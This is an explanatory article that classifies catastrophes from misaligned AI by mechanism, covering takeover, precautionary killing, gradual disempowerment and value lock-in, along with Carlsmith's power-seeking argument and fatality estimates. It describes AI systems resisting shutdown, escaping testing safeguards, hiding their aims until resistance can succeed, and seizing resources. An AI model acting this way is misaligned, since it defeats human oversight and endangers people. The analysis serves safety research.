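# Classifying misaligned AI catastrophes by how the harm is done

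## What is being classified

A misaligned AI system is one that has acquired goals or tendencies that make it behave in ways its developers and users don't intend. Many AI researchers think that such systems could cause a catastrophe if they become capable enough, and they have described many ways this might happen. In some, AI systems seize armies and power grids, while in others people gradually lose their say in how the world runs without any such seizure. Classifying these catastrophes by how the harm is done means identifying how the behaviour of an AI system leads to damage in each case.

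### Misaligned AI

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, is the everyday example. Developers don't intend it. It arises because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to like agreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports a link between sycophantic answers and several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. As a more advanced example, the panel reports that AI systems trying to avoid shutdown have violated their safety instructions in laboratory tests.

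Whether a system is misaligned depends on whose intentions are considered. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives the party intends to pursue. A system can therefore be aligned to its developer and misaligned to its users. This distinction seldom matters for the catastrophes covered here, because neither the developer nor the users want the result.

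Misuse falls outside the definition, because a model that helps a terrorist with a pathogen on request has done what its user intended. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat misuse and misalignment as separate causes of risk for roughly this reason. Alignment also doesn't prevent misuse, since, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, a system that faithfully serves malicious people will work towards bad outcomes.

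Misalignment also differs from ordinary failure. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates hazards in which a model succeeds at something nobody wants from hazards in which it fails at something people do want. Misalignment mostly falls in the first group, as with a chatbot that has learned to please, while a chatbot that gets a date wrong falls in the second. The border isn't sharp, since bad medical advice could come from either.

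An AI can be misaligned and dangerous without being malicious or conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces dangerous behaviour to causes such as a badly specified objective or training that generalises in an unexpected way. Misalignment also does not by itself mean that people have lost control. Uuk and colleagues allow that sufficient safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control.

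### Takeover, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

In a takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against the will of humans. Disempowerment is broader and covers any case where humans lose meaningful influence over what happens to them, whether by takeover or by some slower route. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control need not pass from people to machines, because enough disruption by AI could leave humans without control even if no AI system gained it.

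Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, with no realistic means of getting it back. Delegation alone is not disempowerment. A tax office that lets software assess returns has given up very little if it could go back to human assessors next year.

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. A disaster that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild and still steer their own future. But a large, healthy and prosperous population could live through an existential catastrophe if it permanently lost its influence. A takeover is not automatically an existential catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* ties the badness of a takeover to what comes with it, such as extinction or the loss of humanity's control over its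 future.

"Catastrophe" on its own is a looser term, and authors disagree about where it starts. Chin gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at around a tenth of the world's population affected, or some 800 million people. The exact threshold matters little when classifying by mechanism, because the same mechanism can cause harm on either scale.

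### The causal chain

Part of the confusion in this field comes from the word "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) shows that authors use it for an unwanted event that may occur, and also for the cause of such an event. A list of "AI risks" can therefore put insufficient testing next to human extinction, as if they were rival entries. It helps to lay the causes and effects out in order:

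1. The source of the wrong goal: something in the design or training gives an AI system a goal or tendency that nobody intended.
2. The behaviour: the system acts on it.
3. The damage: the behaviour harms people, or takes something from them.
4. The end state: humanity recovers, or ends up in some lasting condition such as extinction, collapse or survival without influence.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an AI system to breed crops and scores it on yield over three seasons, so the system learns to favour quick yields (the source). It recommends varieties that do very well for a few years but are all vulnerable to the same fungus (the behaviour). Farmers in forty countries plant them, the fungus arrives, and the harvests fail (the damage). The end state is whether the world gets through the resulting famine.

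Each link can vary while the links next to it stay the same. The same three-season scoring might have produced a system that falsified the yield records, or one that tried to get control of the farmland. And the famine might have happened without any bad advice, because automated industry had drained the rivers.

Chin uses a similar sequence of hazard, event and consequence, and generally treats a capability of the model as the hazard. For misalignment it makes more sense to start one step earlier, with the model's goal, because a capable model with the intended goal would not begin this sequence.

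Existing classifications sort by different points in the causal chain. Grey and Segerie sort by who or what bears primary responsibility (people who misuse AI, AI systems themselves, or the interplay of many systems and institutions) to find where to intervene. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* sorts by technical cause and by the path that leads to existential risk. Uuk and colleagues sort by behaviour, using the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until oversight becomes impractical. They also describe a scheme that grades end states by severity and persistence.

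Classifying by mechanism means sorting catastrophes by the third link, the damage. Catastrophes belong in the same class if the AI's behaviour does its harm by the same route, even if the wrong goals arose differently. Two catastrophes that kill everyone by different routes belong in different classes.

This division also shows what a given piece of evidence can support. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in such a chain needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not establish the whole path. Most of the experimental work so far concerns behaviour. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system making working copies of itself without human help), and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating grades the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The main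 weakness they found was that results from artificial test settings may not apply to real use. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well behave differently. Even a flawless demonstration that a model deceives its testers would not show how that deception could kill or disempower anyone.

The step from damage to end state needs an argument too, and Sienicki and Sienicki write it as a sum. In words:

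P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without a disaster)

Here "disaster" means a civilisation-scale disaster, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome after one. With made-up figures, if the chance of disaster is 10% and Q is 0.9, the chance of a disaster that leads to a permanent outcome is 10% × (1 − 0.9) = 1%. The remaining term covers routes to a permanent outcome without a disaster, such as a slow loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against leaving this term out unless one is prepared to assume it is zero.

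### Six mechanisms

The table gives one invented example for each mechanism, together with the sort of defence that would interrupt it.

| Mechanism | What the AI does | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by power-seeking AI | Gathers money, computing power and access until it controls the armed forces and the power grid | Tight limits on what AI systems can reach, monitoring, and a shutdown procedure that works |
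| Killing people as a precaution | Releases a pathogen because people might otherwise switch it off | Keeping the means of mass killing out of its reach, or making peace a better bet for it than attack |
| Destruction as a side effect | Builds factories and power plants until the land can no longer feed anyone | Enforceable limits on industrial expansion, set before it starts |
| Flawed advice and research | Gives engineers a safety test with a subtle error, and they rely on it | Independent checks by people or by unrelated systems |
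| Gradual loss of human influence | Does the work of employees, managers and officials until nothing depends on human consent | Laws and institutions that keep real decisions with people |
| Lock-in of misaligned values | Enforces one set of values and blocks every later attempt to change it | Refusing any grant of authority that people cannot take back |

The right-hand column is the reason for classifying catastrophes this way, because a defence against one mechanism may do nothing against another. For example, several US banks tightened the rules for their own AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) after experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes banks that limit how long an agent can work, block its access to passwords and records, and separate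 it from critical systems.

These are sensible measures against an agent that grabs access it shouldn't have, which is how a takeover would begin. They do little to prevent flawed advice, because a bank's wealth-management agent can give subtly bad recommendations with valid credentials, inside the systems it may use, to people who asked for advice. Password rules also don't affect whether the bank still employs anyone who could overrule its agents. Conversely, a law that reserves certain offices for humans doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen.

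If developers could reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, misalignment would not start any of the six catastrophes in the table. But according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), there is no widely agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI. The defences in the table are for cases where AI systems end up with the wrong goals.

The rows overlap. For example, AI systems that had taken over might then lock in their values permanently, which would put one catastrophe in two rows. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category cleanly, and there is no reason to expect cleaner categories here. The overlap matters little for finding defences, because where one mechanism leads to another, there are two places to intervene.

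Gradual loss of influence and lock-in may not belong under misaligned AI at all. Grey and Segerie classify both as systemic risks, which in their account don't require any single AI system to behave badly. That seems right for some versions, because if every system does exactly what its owner wants and people still end up without influence, the problem lies in how society uses the systems, and alignment research won't fix it. The two mechanisms count as misaligned AI catastrophes only to the extent that the systems involved pursue something other than what people intended.

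Early writing on AI catastrophe dealt mostly with takeover. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* calls misaligned power-seeking AI the most discussed source of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, and says it is what people remember from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of human influence alongside takeover. Wei Dai soon added more scenarios in a comment on the post, including one in which AI systems lock in a faulty version of human values.

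By late 2026 capable agents are in wide use, and Reuters reports that all major US banks deploy them. Some agents have acted without authorization. The most visible case was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists several others. None of the six kinds of catastrophe has happened.

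## Harm as a goal, as a means and as a by-product

Suppose an AI system that runs a mining company poisons a river, and the people downstream die. The AI may have dumped its waste there because that was the cheapest place, because it wanted to clear a village off land with copper under it, or because it wanted the villagers dead. The harm is the same in each case, but what would have prevented it depends on the AI's reason. A cheaper way to treat waste would have saved the village if the AI was only cutting costs, but not if it wanted the land or wanted the villagers dead.

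Harm is terminal if the AI wants it for its own sake, instrumental if the AI does it to achieve something else, and incidental if the AI neither wants nor needs it. "Wants" here means that the system steers towards a result, whether or not it has feelings. Among the six mechanisms, killing people as a precaution is instrumental and destruction as a side effect is mostly incidental. Terminal harm is not a seventh mechanism, because an AI that wanted people dead would still need a way to kill them, most likely a takeover.

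### Two questions

Two questions sort most cases:

1. Would the AI still act if the harm did not occur? If it would, the harm is incidental.
2. If it would not, would the harm's absence defeat its plan even if it got everything else it was after? If so, the harm is terminal. If not, it is instrumental.

The AI that dumps waste in the river harms the villagers as a by-product, and it would just as readily use a river that nobody drank from. The AI that needs the villagers' land for its copper poisons them as a means of getting it. It would have no reason to use a poison that neither sickened them nor drove them away, and no reason to harm them if they sold the land and left. The AI whose goal is to kill the villagers would still have that goal after they handed over the land.

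Philosophers have long argued over a similar distinction, mostly to decide when causing harm is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The usual example compares a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Classifying AI catastrophes doesn't require settling whether the doctrine is right, because an AI's reasons matter here only as a guide to what would stop it. But the debate has produced a useful refinement and many difficult cases.

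In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) separated two ways of harming people as a means. An agent may use its victims, and so benefit from their presence, or it may remove an obstacle they present. Philosophers now call these exploitative and eliminative harm. Quinn suggested that exploitation might be harder to justify than elimination. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, adds that using someone requires their presence, while eliminating them does not.

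This difference affects how a misaligned AI would treat people who run away. An AI that harms villagers because they are in its way has no reason to chase those who flee, unless they might come back, but an AI that uses them as test subjects has a reason to stop them from leaving. When harm is instrumental, it therefore helps to ask whether the plan would have gone better or worse if the victims had never been there.

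### Four cases

The table applies these questions to four cases that come up often in writing about AI catastrophe.

| What the AI does | Would it still act if no harm followed? | Would the lack of harm defeat its plan even if it got everything else? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people so that nobody can switch it off | No | No | Instrumental (eliminative) |
| Takes human bodies apart for their materials | No | No | Instrumental (exploitative) |
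| Builds industry until the climate is unliveable | Yes | Does not arise | Incidental |
| Wants people dead or altered | No | Yes | Terminal |

None of these answers is quite as firm as it looks.

An AI that kills people to remove a threat needs only to ensure that nobody can switch it off. A pathogen that put everyone into a permanent coma would do this as well as one that killed them. So if "the harm" means death, the AI would still act without it, and killing the whole human race counts as a side effect. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) discusses the same problem for human agents. A man who defends himself with a flame-thrower needs to stop his attacker but doesn't need him to die. Even a pilot who bombs civilians to make their government surrender needs them only to look dead until it does, a point McMahan takes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett.

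Quinn asked whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and whether they come to harm through it, rather than whether the agent intends the harm itself. McMahan objects that this test is too broad. If I ask my uncle to close my car windows in a storm and lightning kills him, I have involved him for my own purposes and he has died as a result. McMahan would therefore require the agent to believe that the effect it intends is harmful, or is enough to cause a serious harm or a high probability of one. This gives the sensible answer for the pathogen. When using the two questions, the simplest fix is to let "the harm" cover whatever the AI needs to happen to people, which for the pathogen is their incapacity.

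Using human bodies as material raises the same problem in a worse form. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's story of cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit. The explorers have dynamite, and Foot considers whether they could say that they don't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought the suggestion ridiculous but admitted that it is hard to say where the line falls. An AI that wants the carbon in people's bodies is in the explorers' position. Nobody can lose all their carbon and be unharmed, so asking what the AI would do "if the harm did not occur" describes an impossible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of this "problem of closeness".

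A more practical difficulty with this case is that, although it is exploitative in principle, an AI would gain almost nothing from people's presence, because human bodies are a tiny part of the living matter on Earth. It would take them along with the forests. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) accordingly lists dismantling the biosphere for energy and materials under industrial expansion, next to boiling the oceans. That seems the right place, since a slight reluctance to kill people would be enough to make the AI get its carbon elsewhere.

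Ruining the climate is the clearest case of incidental harm, though there is no sharp line between it and elimination. McMahan imagines someone fleeing a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge with a hiker on it. Shaking the bridge to make the hiker fall off would kill her as a means, whereas running across while foreseeing that she will be shaken off would kill her as a side effect. An AI that covered the planet in factories would harm people in both ways. Its waste heat would kill farmers it had no dealings with, and its bulldozers would clear other farmers off the next building site.

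An AI that at first kills people as a by-product could also come to kill them as a means. John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, doubts that people would do nothing while the oceans boiled. He expects them to fight, and the AI to exterminate them to end the threat.

When an AI alters humans, whether the harm is a goal or a means depends on what the AI wants. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they approve of it highly. If the AI wants approval and would be just as satisfied to earn it, the rewiring is a means. But if it wants human brains in a particular state, that state is itself the harm, even though its harmfulness isn't why the AI wants it. This counts as terminal harm because nothing else would satisfy the AI.

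First impressions can also mislead people who apply these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Everyone disapproves of an AI that kills millions, so people will be inclined to say that it meant to kill them, even when it merely didn't care whether they lived.

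### Why an AI might want to harm people

Most arguments about AI catastrophe don't depend on the AI being malicious. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would still destroy it. But Greenblatt thinks an AI could pursue harm as an end in itself, mainly because of how developers train AI systems.

People write the training text, set the tasks and rate the answers. Developers can't directly reward a system for doing what they really want, so they reward measurable proxies, such as a good rating, and the system may come to care about the proxy itself. Many of the available proxies concern people, and sycophantic chatbots are a mild example of a system pursuing one. An AI could therefore end up with preferences about humans in particular, and killing or remaking people might be the easiest way to satisfy some of those preferences.

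In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very weak preference about humans would outweigh the gain. Because preferences form messily, he found it hard to be confident that an AI would have no preferences about the civilisation that made it. The argument works equally well for slight dislike as for slight kindness, though readers tend to take it as hopeful because slight kindness would save us. Christiano himself said that an AI may just not like humans very much. He also mentioned AIs that are impatient, or that want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre. Those preferences would be deadly too, but the deaths would be a by-product.

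Greenblatt mentions threats as another possible source of killing. If another powerful party cares about humans, an AI might threaten to hurt them to extract something from that party. He groups this with active wishes to harm and notes that it could lead to outcomes worse than death. The harm is instrumental by the two questions, since the AI would be satisfied if the other party gave in and nobody got hurt.

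Even so, Greenblatt thinks active wishes to kill are "pretty unlikely", because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. For example, an AI that training had left with a desire for human praise might, on reflection, care about praise in general. It could produce far more praise by building new minds than by rewiring eight billion existing ones. A commenter on Greenblatt's post expects roughly this outcome, with crude simulated humans constantly praising the AI's work. That would be bleak, but it gives the AI no reason to hurt anyone alive today.

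This argument depends on a powerful AI reflecting on its preferences and tidying them up, which Levin doubts. He says that when current AI systems defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. He expects some future systems to do the same, even to the point of killing everyone at great sacrifice and risk to themselves. An AI playing a villain would not stop because it noticed that its preferences were oddly specific. Levin cites no studies to support his description of current systems, and Greenblatt offers no experiments to support his own view, so the dispute depends on how much future AI systems will resemble today's.

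### Baumann's typology of extreme suffering

Since terminal harm could include things worse than death, it helps to compare how researchers classify those. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, deals with risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, meaning several orders of magnitude more than exists now. He sorts them into three types:

- Incidental: someone pursues a goal efficiently and suffering comes with it, although nobody is trying to cause any. Factory farming is his model for this, though it is too small to qualify.
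- Agential: someone actively wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or carries out a threat in an escalating conflict.
- Natural: suffering occurs without any powerful agent, as it does among wild animals.

Natural suffering has no counterpart among AI catastrophes, because by definition they begin with something an AI does. If an AI spread wildlife to other planets, the animals' suffering would count as incidental under Baumann's scheme.

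The other two types resemble incidental and terminal harm but have different boundaries. Baumann's incidental type includes experiments on minds that can suffer, such as an AI that simulates vast numbers of people to learn how humans behave. If the AI would run the same simulations without the suffering, the harm is also incidental by the two questions. If it is studying how people respond to pain, it needs the pain, and the harm is instrumental and exploitative. Threats differ in the opposite direction, since Baumann counts them as agential.

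In effect, he has no separate class for harm as a means. He puts each such case in one of the other two classes, depending on whether anyone is trying to hurt someone. This suits his subject, where cruelty is a large part of the worry, but for AI catastrophes it would hide the most familiar case, in which an AI kills people without malice because they are in its way.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt is unusual in putting numbers on all three kinds of harm. He estimates that after a takeover about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them without consent into an extremely different person, so the total includes the brain-rewiring case.

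These are guesses by one person, Greenblatt, who calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Nobody has data to check them against, but the arithmetic is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter most.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Share of people expected to die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | about 30% | 15% |
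| An active wish to harm people | 8% | no figure | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | no figure | 25% | 5% |

The rows correspond only roughly to incidental, terminal and instrumental harm, because the expansion row also includes harm to people who get slightly in the way and the active-wish row also includes threats.

The figure for industrial expansion starts from Greenblatt's guess of an 85% chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, or would have some outside incentive to. He gives a 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing each other. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% in which people mostly survive. He then allows for AIs that care a good deal, which cuts the 20% to 15% and raises survival to 72%. Allowing for AIs that don't want rapid expansion raises survival to about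 75%, which leaves the 25% in the table. The expected deaths are 15% from extinction, 7% from other futures in which a large share of people die, and about 7% from futures in which fewer do.

For extinction, one can multiply the chances of escaping each cause:

P(extinction) = 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

Simply adding the three figures gives 24%. Greenblatt rounds to 25%. For deaths, he takes the 25% of futures in which everyone dies and adds the people who die in the remaining 75%, where he puts the toll at about 35%:

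Expected deaths = 25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. In futures without extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people (14 points out of 85) and the takeover kills about 21% (20 points out of 95). An active wish to harm adds perhaps 3%, if it kills most people in the cases where it doesn't kill all of them. If the three are independent, 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 64% survive and 36% die. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that cares nothing for people is more dangerous in all three ways, and that overlap would lower the 36% somewhat.

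The result depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. The commenter who imagined the flattering simulations puts that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, slight concern saves people in only 0.15 × 0.8 = 12% of futures, and industrial expansion becomes deadly in most of the rest.

Levin expects a takeover to kill around 89% of people, a much higher estimate than Greenblatt's. He thinks it would kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. He expects people to fight back, and he argues that societies under attack hold up until their defences fail and then collapse suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He also thinks that only a narrow range of circumstances would lead to the death of about half of humanity. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern, in that most kill nobody and about half of the rest kill everyone on board.

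The point about resistance matters most for Greenblatt's figures, because if it applied, many of his partial disasters would become extinctions. But it applies only if people can still cause trouble, and Greenblatt's industrial expansion takes place after the AIs hold effectively all power.

Some of the gap between 50% and 89% may also arise because Levin and Greenblatt count different outcomes as takeovers. Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Adding half of the 8 points to the 29 and dividing by 37 gives 89%. So he appears to count as takeovers only the futures in which more than 1% of people die, whereas Greenblatt would include a bloodless one. If 10 of Levin's 63 points were bloodless takeovers, his figure would drop to 33/47, or about 70%.

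Both men say the disagreement shouldn't change what most people do about AI risk. Greenblatt's reason is that even a takeover everyone survived would disempower humanity and probably make the future much worse.

### How much concern for humans would be enough

The division helps in judging how much an AI would have to care about people to spare them. Where the harm would be incidental, the AI would need to care only very slightly. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive through an industrial expansion would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a willingness to give up slightly more than that could be enough.

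An AI would need far more concern for people to avoid instrumental harm than to avoid incidental harm. Suppose, with made-up figures, that killing most people would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 90% to 95%. To hold back, it would have to value those lives at more than a twentieth of everything it hoped to win, which is at least 50 million times the concern that would prevent the incidental deaths. Greenblatt thinks only a large concern, something like one of the AI's top priorities, could greatly reduce instrumental deaths.

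He says the same of terminal harm, although the amount of concern needed depends on how strongly the AI wants the harm. Slight concern for people could outweigh a faint dislike of them, but it would not stop an AI that strongly wants to hurt them. Making the harm unnecessary for the AI's other plans would not stop it either.

The more an AI would lose by sparing people, the more it would have to care about them to do so. That loss corresponds only roughly to whether the harm is a goal, a means or a by-product. Killing people for the materials in their bodies is harm as a means, but a little concern would prevent it because the AI would lose little by sparing them. Two AIs in an industrial race might lose so much by slowing down that it would take a great deal of concern to prevent even deaths that are a by-product.

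Greenblatt's figures also give a rough idea of how much it would help if developers failed to align AI systems but could guarantee that the systems cared slightly about human survival. In his calculation for industrial expansion, before the allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, this guarantee would raise the 85% to 100% and cut the chance of mass death from about 28% to 15%. It would do little to stop an AI from killing people in order to win.

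## Takeover by AI systems that seek power

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, access or control because they help with many goals. An AI system could therefore try to take over the world without any interest in ruling it. In the usual account, the AI has a quite different goal, which control over money, machines and people would help it achieve.

### From a wrong goal to a takeover

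A freight company might train an AI system to run its deliveries and score it on how many deliveries the company's records show as on time. The AI could develop the goal of keeping the records looking good for its own sake, for as long as possible. At first this would make little difference, because the easiest way to get good records is to deliver on time.

As the AI becomes more capable, it finds other ways to improve the delivery records. Money would buy more lorries, and computing power would let it plan better and run more copies of itself. The managers could get in the way by changing how the company records deliveries or replacing the AI with a newer system. To have a reason to get money and stay switched on, the AI only has to work out that it could do little to improve the records otherwise. It doesn't have to value money for its own sake or fear being switched off.

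Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists ways an AI might then gain power. It could earn or steal money, buy or break into computers, pay or threaten people to work for it, influence politics and develop new technology. Carlsmith thinks an AI could control automated factories, vehicles and weapons more easily than ones that need human staff, so a takeover would become easier as the economy automates. But an AI could also gain most of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want, so a takeover need not begin with anything that looks like an attack.

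People normally correct a machine that misbehaves. An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to avoid correction, but while it is weak, open resistance would only get it shut down, so its best course may be to do what people want. Carlsmith points out that it could keep behaving well long after developers release it, until something makes resistance more likely to succeed, such as other AI systems throwing society into disorder. The freight AI's years of punctual deliveries would therefore be little evidence of what it would do once nobody could stop it.

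There may be no clear moment when people lose the ability to reverse the process. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI has made so many backup copies of itself that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. In another, it controls weapons so powerful that continuing to fight it would be ruinous. People might then agree to share power with it, but Carlsmith doubts this would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more.

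He doesn't think such an AI would necessarily succeed. People might catch AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure and respond with recalls, new laws and international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the US to cut back on nuclear power. That response could fail if AI capabilities grew faster than people could react or if safer systems cost too much to compete with the dangerous ones.

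### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

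A chess program plans and beats every human, but winning at chess brings little power, and the program has no information about the people who could unplug it. An AI that runs a company's strategy might well plan, excel at tasks that bring power, and take into account that people could unplug it.

The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

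| Premise | Probability | Carlsmith's main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI may not progress fast enough |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems without planning or strategic awareness may do the work |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and tests may reveal most problems |
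| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier, smaller failures may prompt people to act |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future that the AIs create might be a good one |

Multiplying the six gives the chance that all of them are true:

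0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warns that an argument with many premises can produce too low a figure, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed.

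The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It is less clear whether any current agent has the strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall probability of about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the third, fourth and fifth premises, which depend on whether an AI with a somewhat wrong goal would seek power, and how much.

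### Why many goals favour staying on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as gaining power. Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea, also lists self-preservation, better thinking, new technology and more resources.

Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Someone who knows nothing about the AI's goal should think each of the four outcomes equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it prefers to stay on is three in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 in 100.

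These figures assume that the AI can choose among the three outcomes if it stays on. If the outcome were random instead, the AI would be weighing shutdown against the average of the three, and random preferences would favour shutdown as often as staying on. Gallow proves a general version of this for any choice between two acts in *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical paper on Bostrom's claim. Staying on is therefore more attractive to an AI that can steer events than to one that can't, which is partly why capability matters so much in Carlsmith's argument.

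Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, and his colleagues proved the best-known theorem on the subject in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they published in its final form in 2021. They use a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. A state gives the agent more power if, averaged over the rewards it might care about, it can expect to do better from there on:

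Power of a state = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (best total reward starting from the state − reward in the state itself)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. The formula leaves out the reward in the present state because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

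The theorem compares two irreversible moves. If the first leads to everything the second does, apart from a change of labels, and perhaps to more, then the first is the best move for at least as many goals as the second. Turner and his colleagues count goals by taking any assignment of rewards to states and shuffling it in every possible way.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the result with one of their examples. An agent can enter a room on the left, enter a slightly better connected room on the right, or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, while each room has several states the agent can move between. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut down. If we swap the values of shutdown and a state in the right-hand room, the agent will go right instead. The 3 could be assigned to any of several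 states in the rooms, but to only one shutdown state.

Turner and his colleagues conjecture that an agent that cares enough about the future would also tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, distinguishes the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue so much of it that humanity would be permanently disempowered. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorem mostly supports the first claim, but only the third implies a takeover.

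Gallow adds that pursuing power has drawbacks. He would find a billion dollars useful but won't try to make it, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligent AI. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes that we know what the AI wants. He seems to me to dismiss the reply too quickly. For almost any goal that takes time, an AI that can make a fortune in a minute gives up less by doing so than one that needs ten years.

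Gallow also works out what a perfectly rational AI would do if its desires were chosen at random. It would lean slightly towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. These leanings can be weak. In one illustration with three options, the AI picks the most favoured 38% of the time and the least favoured 29%. Continuing to run might even leave more to chance than shutting down, if the AI is new and disruptive. Gallow concludes that the three leanings give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

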